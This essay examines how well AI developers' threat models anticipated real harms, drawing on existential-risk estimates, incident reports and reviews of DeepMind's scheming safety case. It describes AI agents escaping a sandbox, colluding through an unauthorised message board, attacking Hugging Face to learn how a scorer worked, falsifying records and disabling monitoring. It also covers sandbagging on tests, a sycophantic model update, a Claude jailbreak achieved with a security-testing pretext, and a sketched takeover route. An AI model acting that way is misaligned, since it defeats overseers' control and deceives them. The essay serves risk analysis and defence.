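Near-accidents provide more data. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), a report for the NRC, Minarick and Kukielka estimated how likely each event recorded from 1969 to 1979 had been to end in severe core damage. Their estimates totaled 1.7 to 4.5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the earlier study's rate for core melts. Even if that study had underestimated the rate by EPRI's maximum factor of four, the rate would have been only 0.2 per 1,000.

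The comparison is imperfect because severe core damage is a broader category than a core melt. A few events, including Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry, also dominate the total, and plants changed after each of them. So it is unclear how much of the gap comes from missing routes and how much from poor estimates for listed ones. But the near-accidents cast doubt on the more reassuring view among Lewis's reviewers, and this evidence is available only because somebody kept records of reactors that almost failed.

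### Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk

Forecasters of existential catastrophe from AI, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, have no such operating record. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one of the most careful attempts to put a number on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits one route into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

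1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that people still want to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
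5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Someone who is now certain of the first premise but keeps his original figures for the rest would get about 8%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his calculation gives a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, though he calls it an especially unprincipled adjustment. The adjustment corresponds to "all other problems", and the students' answers are a reason to suspect that it is too small. He leaves out two other groups of routes entirely: AI that gives power to the wrong people, and misaligned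 AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, thinks 5% is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objects to the form of the argument as well as the numbers. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, so six premises give an answer near 1.5% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. He thinks people also underestimate how much more likely the later premises should become if the first few come true, since whoever predicted those probably understood something.

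Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by including a version with three premises, which also gives about 5%. It is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six and had tried to keep his figures consistent. But it allows a direct comparison, since Soares filled in the same three premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
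| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed, flawed systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Most of the disagreement remains when both men use the same list of premises. They differ most on the last premise, by a factor of almost five. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a survivable warning is unlikely. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and intense international coordination, and cites the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

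In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) argues that survival requires many things to go right. For example, a leading developer needs enough time, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. Failure at any one of these could be enough to cause disaster, and he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

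Tversky and Koehler's support theory gives a reason to be wary of both presentations. Each of Carlsmith's premises is a point at which the catastrophe might not happen, so his list spells out the ways to survive. According to the theory, this should make disaster seem less likely, while Soares's presentation should make it seem more likely because it spells out the ways to fail. Both effects should occur even if the reader learns no new facts.

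Soares's figure also omits deliberate misuse, which he considers more manageable if everything else has gone well. A commenter called titotal pointed out that the argument assumes, without stating it, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended this assumption by arguing that human intelligence is weak compared with what deliberate design could achieve. He may be right, but the assumption is a separate claim that needs its own probability.

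### Many routes can carry little risk

If a hundred independent routes each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, their combined probability is about 1%, less than that of a single route at 5%. Routes can also share a necessary step. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI has many advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that each could be enough for it to outperform them quickly at science and engineering. If so, refuting one advantage barely weakens the conclusion. But if every route from that outcome to disaster also requires the AI to defeat human resistance, and the chance of that is 10%, the total probability of disaster by these routes cannot exceed 10%, however many advantages anyone lists.

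Carlsmith makes a similar point about conditions for survival. Soares had suggested, as an illustration, that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying their chances of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. He also doubted that his own premises missed most of the danger, because nearly every story of AI catastrophe he knew of involved strong incentives and a hard technical problem. The car experiment weakens that reassurance, because the stories people think of are a poor guide to the ones they miss.

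The length of Soares's list is no better a guide. If survival requires ten things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is about 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they always succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they depend on humanity's general competence. He concedes that listing more problems cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

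## Which AI harms came by routes the threat models had named

Nuclear engineers could settle part of their argument about missing routes because reactors had a record of accidents and near-accidents. AI developers have published threat models only since 2023, but by December 2026 enough serious incidents had occurred for a similar check on a much smaller scale.

A fair check uses the last threat model the developer published before the event. The route counts as named if the developer had described it and treated it as a real danger. Otherwise it counts as discounted, crowded out or unlisted, in the senses used for the surprise attacks.

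Whether a threat model had named the route to a harm depends on how closely its description has to match the event. "Cyberattack" covers almost anything one computer can do to another, so accepting a term that broad would suggest that developers had foreseen most incidents, while requiring the victim's name would suggest that they had foreseen none. A workable standard, which has to be applied to every incident, is whether a safety team that read the description beforehand would have known what to guard.

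### ChatGPT and users in distress

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

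OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was nine days old when the rollout began. None of the three dangers it tracked resembled a chatbot that agrees too readily with someone who is unwell. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from the framework and planned to address it through the Model Spec (its statement of how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

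Keeping persuasion as a risk category would probably not have helped much with sycophancy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the category's old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. A sycophantic model can do harm by making people surer of what they already believe, which a test of how well a model wins arguments would not measure.

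The framework did not include this route, but OpenAI knew about it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec discouraged it, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model. None of this work was part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Attention to these other harms seems to have crowded out this route.

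Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to the model's training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Both the training and the trial therefore rewarded the model for pleasing people.

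Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users might be vulnerable. By its estimate, 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every million weekly users, that is 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people, with some overlap.

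These figures estimate how many people were in distress. They don't show how many ChatGPT had harmed, because people also have psychotic episodes without chatbots. Small errors can also distort the figures, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, the reported rate would be about 0.05% even if nobody was ill.

OpenAI's test results from the same month are more useful for judging the threat model. It scored two versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations, giving the percentage of answers that met its standards:

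| Subject of the conversations | August 2025 version | Updated version | Already in baseline safety tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | Yes |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | No |
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 27% | 92% | No |

The older version did best on the one subject that OpenAI had long tested for. The gap could be partly due to the test itself, because the three sets of conversations may not have been equally hard and OpenAI chose them to provoke bad answers. The clinicians who graded the answers also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. But the scores were similar once OpenAI worked on all three subjects, which suggests that its earlier neglect of the other two contributed to the gap.

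The August version came out three months after OpenAI had promised to add tests for sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress at launch. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline tests for future releases.

It is for the courts to decide whether ChatGPT caused serious harm. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Florida later sued too, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking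 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users by November 2026. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

The suicide cases belong to a different class from the April update because OpenAI was already testing for suicide risk. If the allegations are true, the tests or the safeguards were inadequate, possibly because danger can build up over a long conversation in which each message looks ordinary. OpenAI has since worked on recognising such patterns, which it calls a difficult, long-term challenge.

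The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so OpenAI could fairly object that it was never meant to cover these harms. But a small risk to each user can add up to a large harm when many people use the same model, and nobody can see that total by examining one conversation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment, or sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took some internal data and four private code repositories.

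OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

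Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

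The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material, so their counts are approximate. Their broad account matches OpenAI's own.

This route counts as named because OpenAI had published its main elements in advance, and a safety team that had read them would have known to guard the sandbox. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to control every other risk. It also planned to research models that could carry out a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the break-in, covers models that evade their developer's controls, although it calls most of its levels for loss of control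 "exploratory".

The published descriptions left out a good deal. OpenAI had considered that a model might collude with the models overseeing it, but had not described hundreds of agents working together or attacking an outside company for clues about a test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things that were unexpected: the scale of the attack, the amount of communication, the agents' goals, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their efforts to falsify records of what they had done. Cotra already knew about the break-in at that point and had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers.

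If an expert could know the outcome and still guess the route wrongly, nobody could reasonably have expected OpenAI to describe that route in full a year earlier. It is less clear how much the missing details mattered. A secure sandbox would hold an agent whatever its motive, but the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the incident that assessing weaknesses separately can hide the ways agents might combine them.

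OpenAI also had a series of warnings. In May, agents in training left messages for one another and gained internet access they were not supposed to have, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

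OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. The company did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI says the restrictions on the test environment had reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have helped, an automated system that reviews agents' actions in its products, but had not been using it in these tests. When OpenAI ran the system on records of the attack after the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The framework required safeguards against misaligned models with High cyber capability for "large-scale internal deployment", but a test is arguably not a deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, had pointed out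 that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered these safeguards.

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

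OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He was objecting to unfair treatment more than denying that anyone could have foreseen the attack. Shortly after the break-in became public, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had seen agents escape from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had recorded dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

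OpenAI's technical report makes a better defence, attributing the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is partly persuasive. OpenAI could have predicted that some agents would try to escape, because models have long looked for unintended ways to score well, but it would have been much harder to predict that 700 of them would attack another company together. The lawsuit may depend on which of these OpenAI needed to foresee.

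### Hackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had found and stopped a spying campaign in which attackers used its Claude model. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group sponsored by the Chinese state tried to hack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

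OpenAI's framework had included a very similar route seven months earlier. One of its signs of High cyber capability was the ability to automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework didn't specify who the attackers might be, but a safety team would still have known from this description what to look for.

However, the match is with a competitor's framework. Anthropic's main safety policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the case is better evidence that the industry had foreseen this route than that Anthropic's own list was adequate. Anthropic did have a specialist team working on the problem. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the company's Threat Intelligence group, which investigates real cases of misuse.

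The attackers got in even though threat models had named the route. They told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences, and the model complied. People then discovered the campaign by investigating what was actually happening, much as the police and the FBI stopped most of the terrorist plots in Dahl's study.

Later incidents at OpenAI also matched risks the company had named. On 19 July 2026, in separate test runs, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to parts of the company's own computer systems. The framework had listed hacking "OpenAI infrastructure" among the dangers of Critical cyber capability. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In 2025, OpenAI had added models that undermine their safeguards to its research list.

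Criminals and governments have kept trying to misuse AI. The malware catalogue Malpedia links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 labels for separate groups or campaigns, compared with one for the spying case. The labels alone do not show how many involved hacking or how many succeeded.

| Incident | What the developer had published beforehand | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Discouraged in the Model Spec, absent from the framework | Crowded out |
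| Alleged encouragement of suicide by ChatGPT | Tested before release, outside the framework | Named, outside the framework |
| Spying campaign using Claude | A threshold for automated hacking, in OpenAI's framework | Named by a competitor |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | A warning about models that bypass sandboxing | Named, but without cooperation between agents |
| Agents disabling OpenAI's monitoring | A research category for models that undermine safeguards | Named |

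None of these harms clearly came by a route that had been considered and discounted, although such discounting was common before the surprise attacks of 1941, 1973 and 2001. The difference may be in the evidence available. Official inquiries into those attacks obtained the defenders' private letters and forecasts, whereas AI developers publish the threats they take seriously but seldom those they have rejected. OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion is an exception. California may eventually obtain more evidence, but it complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

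### Harms that nobody has seen

Five incidents are too few to support a percentage, and they are not a random sample. Four involve OpenAI, which published a detailed framework and unusually full accounts of what went wrong. If a company published neither, its incidents could not be compared with its threat models. METR has urged developers to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious, which would give a better sample of that kind of harm only.

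The sample probably makes threat models look better than they are. Developers search for the harms they have named, so they tend to find those. A harm that arrives by an unlisted route may go unnoticed, or people may attribute it to another cause. Slow harms such as gradual disempowerment do not appear in the sample because they do not happen on a particular date. The mental health case came to light partly because OpenAI had begun to measure distress among its users.

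None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they are limited evidence about whether the threat models have named the routes to larger harms. Nuclear engineers dealt with the same difficulty by estimating how close each near-accident had come to severe damage. The Hugging Face attack has so far been judged only informally. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating that models did six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

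A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Cotra by what mechanism this would happen, and doubted that most of the obvious ones would be available within six months. Cotra's expanded answer describes agents that hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents gain control of how it develops AI, while governments and armies come to depend on the results. Cotra estimated that agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, which is little evidence of how likely the later steps are. The 50% is an impression of distance and cannot be used as a probability.

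Other routes that developers have named have produced no known harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all guard against biological weapons, but there is no publicly known case of a novice using an AI model to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Automated AI research has not led to any known disaster either. The danger may have been smaller than developers thought, their safeguards may have worked, or it may be too early.

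These explanations are hard to tell apart from incident records, because prevention leaves little evidence. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen and the user gives up, the developer has a record of the refusal but doesn't learn whether the user was a student, a tester or a terrorist, or whether a terrorist would have managed the remaining steps. The spying campaign is well documented because the attackers got far enough for Anthropic to investigate.

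The absence of attacks is also weak evidence because attacks can be unlikely even without a safeguard. In the invented example, route A had a 4% chance of an attack each year before the safeguard and a 0.4% chance after it. The probability of three years without an attack would be about 88% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so three such years would be little evidence that the safeguard worked. If the rates stayed constant, it would take about 63 years without an attack to favour the lower rate by ten to one.

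## Searching a threat model for missing routes

A developer can keep the mechanisms named in its threat model and have someone look for missing routes to harm, which is faster than waiting for incidents to reveal them. In 2026 a small outside team did this with an argument Google DeepMind had published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case in May 2025. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims. They argued that it could not do severe harm inside the company even if it had bad ones, in two steps:

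1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human (the ability to get round oversight) and at least basic situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment).
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.

The stealth requirement comes from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cites the models' limited situational awareness as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low.

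In a fault tree, the two abilities would sit under an AND gate, so the tests only have to rule out one of them. This saves a lot of work but is valid only if every route to severe harm requires both abilities. Israeli analysts made a similar assumption about Egyptian air power in 1973.

### A separate list of routes

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people tested the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

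Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then modelled the system, brainstormed routes to harm, worked out four of them in detail and checked DeepMind's evidence. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, to offset the developer's temptation to show that it was safe. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

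| Route | What the model needs | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits this | Probably situational awareness, generally not stealth | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | Only the ability to act on its own | High without strong oversight |
| A misaligned model attacks directly | Some of both, but less than DeepMind assumed | Low for bioweapons, up to medium-high for disabling safeguards |
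| An employee mistakenly gives a model too much access | Coding or hacking skill | Moderate |

The second and fourth routes avoid DeepMind's gate because they don't require the model to have stealth or situational awareness. In a direct attack, the deployment might supply part of what the model lacks. The model's instructions may tell it where it is running, its memory may collect facts over many sessions, and a chain of steps that each look harmless may together cause harm. DeepMind had mainly tested the model without this surrounding software.

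The plausibility ratings are the team's own judgements, but a later incident allows a rough check. In one of the reviewers' examples, a safety researcher tests an agent in a badly isolated environment and the agent escapes. The reviewers also suggested that many copies of a model, each with limited access, might communicate through shared resources and do together what none could do alone. The review is dated 27 April 2026, eleven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not described agents cooperating in this way in its published threat models.

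The reviewers wrote the route down even though they worked part-time and had little access to the developer. This hardly counts as a forecast, because they listed dozens of possibilities, had a different company in mind, and included cooperation between agents among the topics that needed more study.

DeepMind already knew much of what the review found. The review lists 20 specific doubts about the argument's logic, and DeepMind had raised ten of them itself, including the possibility that a model might act too fast for its overseers. In other work, DeepMind had also named mistakes and interactions between many agents as kinds of risk, although its safety framework did not cover them. Somebody needed to be responsible for assessing these routes; more imagination would not have helped, because DeepMind had already thought of them.

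The reviewers also found that many of DeepMind's tests added little evidence. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The model might also have recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose, and DeepMind had taken no measures to rule this out. The reviewers concluded that the results only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

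### Two expensive mistakes

The reviewers challenged the claim about stealth with two corporate disasters. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, though the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper limit. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

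One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample if that premise is taken literally. Knight Capital's loss was not severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold.

Both disasters were mistakes, but most of DeepMind's argument concerns a model that intends harm. Whether mistakes count depends on how broad the main claim is. In DeepMind's diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text usually adds "via scheming". The reviewers took the broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims. If so, an accident that oversight failed to prevent is a fair counter-example.

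The accidents are still somewhat relevant to the narrower claim, because a code reviewer can see a change but not the motive behind it. If an honest error can get through, so can a deliberate flaw that looks like one. But companies make a huge number of changes, and the famous failures are the few that nobody caught, so they don't show how often flaws get through.

Suppose that checks catch 99% of dangerous changes. A saboteur with one attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, but the checks would catch 99 of them on average. A company would probably sack a human employee long before the 100th attempt, but it might keep using an AI model that writes much of its code if each rejected change looked like an ordinary bug. The stealth a model needs therefore depends on how many attempts it gets and whether anyone looks for a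 pattern in its errors, and neither disaster provides evidence about these.

The two cases are even less relevant to situational awareness, because a saboteur has to know which change would do damage, and the people who caused these accidents did not.

The review mentions in passing a better example, the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He deliberately deceived the bank to get around its controls, but he wanted to make money rather than harm the bank.

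### What happened to the argument

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, but it had changed its approach ten days before the review, in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). That version replaced the exploratory approach to misalignment with a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness. To reach this level, a model only has to be able to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", with enough awareness of its setting that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from its own internal use.

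If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities that the risk scenarios require. This is still an argument from inability and depends on having the right scenarios. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) does have a section on controlling AI systems. Its assessment of weapons risks also covers deliberate underperformance on tests, one of the gaps the reviewers identified.

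Two of the reviewers later reworked the argument with a new team. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. They divide all unacceptable harm into harm with human malice and harm without it, then divide the second group into scheming and mistakes. Divisions like these include every harm, even if nobody has thought of how it would arise.

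The team allows a total 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, a figure they admit they did not derive from anything. They allot 1 in 20,000 to malice and 1 in 40,000 each to scheming and mistakes. They analyse only scheming and leave the others to separate safety cases outside the project, so three-quarters of the permitted risk lies in categories they did not examine. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents would both count as mistakes under this classification, so they are weaker evidence about scheming than the original review implied.

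Barrett and colleagues also withdrew the premise that oversight works as well on AI as on people. They now favour dropping the claim of inability and relying on controls, such as checks on the code and physical limits on the robot. They then compared their work with British government guidance on human insiders and found more omissions, including an AI that influences employees or helps an outsider get access. Using a list from a neighbouring field took little effort, and it revealed routes they had missed after months of work on the subject.

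A developer can avoid the confusion over DeepMind's claim by stating a narrow scope. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covers sabotage caused largely by a model's own actions and explicitly excludes sycophancy and any threat in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. The scope is clear to readers, but someone still has to assess the excluded threats.

### Red teams and structured techniques

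A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, which resembles the first of the 9/11 Commission's four steps. AI companies can now do this on a large scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and nine risk areas. That much testing is likely to find many new ways to cause the harms in those nine areas, but it may never cover harms outside them.

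Adversarial testing finds more than ordinary testing. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in around 2 to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor acted as a red team. The auditor builds its scenarios from short descriptions it is given, so those descriptions limit what it is likely to find. Human testers can also notice a problem that no planned test covers, as some did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

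In a key-assumptions check, a team writes down what an argument takes for granted and asks what would follow if each assumption were false. Barrett and colleagues did this with four assumptions from DeepMind's case, including that AI stealth resembles human stealth, and judged none of them close enough to the truth to rely on. The technique suits discounted routes because the team has to re-examine why it discounted them. In 1999, the FAA's analysts would have had to write down their assumption that hijackers want to negotiate, then ask what hijackers would do if they didn't want to.

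In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. This makes it easier to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. Experiments on the technique have mostly measured how many reasons people give and how confident they feel, not whether the reasons are right. If support theory is right, listing ways to fail also makes failure seem more likely, so a pre-mortem is better for finding routes than for estimating how likely they are.

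Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more thoroughly. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation. They put the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then look for evidence against each explanation. Heuer's description, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The experimental results are much less favourable:

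- The version that the UK Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief.
- In an experiment with professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis, ACH significantly reduced the bias only among those who had not.
- In a test of 50 intelligence analysts, those who used ACH were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method.
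- Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the table on 161 people. Putting explanations in the rows and evidence in the columns reduced bias, but ACH's own layout did not.

Two arithmetic steps improved the 50 analysts' estimates more than ACH did. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

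These experiments mostly gave people the explanations, so they tested how well people weigh explanations rather than how well they think of new ones. If the true explanation is missing from the list, an analyst can fill in the whole table correctly and still choose a wrong one. The results are a reason to have several people make independent judgements before discussing them, as DeepMind's reviewers did in their first reading.

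### Looking at what users do

A developer can also find unforeseen routes by studying how people already use its models. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system in which AI models summarise millions of conversations and group similar ones, so that staff can see patterns without reading the chats. The groups come from the conversations themselves, so one may show a use that nobody had thought to list. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The pattern across accounts revealed the abuse, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

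Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from such systems, Clio removes personal details and discards small groups of chats, for example fewer than 50. At that threshold, a pattern in a sample of a million conversations would have to appear in at least one in 20,000 to be kept. Signs of suicidal planning would easily meet that threshold if they were as common in the sample as among OpenAI's weekly users, but Clio would discard a dozen conversations with someone planning an attack.

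Anthropic's later studies used similar methods to answer narrower questions. Its Economic Index, which began in 2025, matches conversations to work tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1.5 million conversations that looked for signs of people handing over their judgement to Claude, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. This is useful evidence about a slow harm that capability tests miss, but the researchers had to identify the harm before they could look for it.

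Usage data shows only what people have already begun to do, on systems that the developer can see. Customer conversations would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing, because the agents were running in an internal test. Grouping the agents' logs might have revealed it, since their messages were easily numerous enough to form a group that someone would notice.

### When to stop

No search can prove that a list is complete, but two independent searches give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose that one team lists 12 routes, another lists ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it probably found about half of all the routes that exist. That puts the total at 20. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ routes with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

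$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Together the two teams have found 16 routes, so about four remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because both will list the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the routes are.

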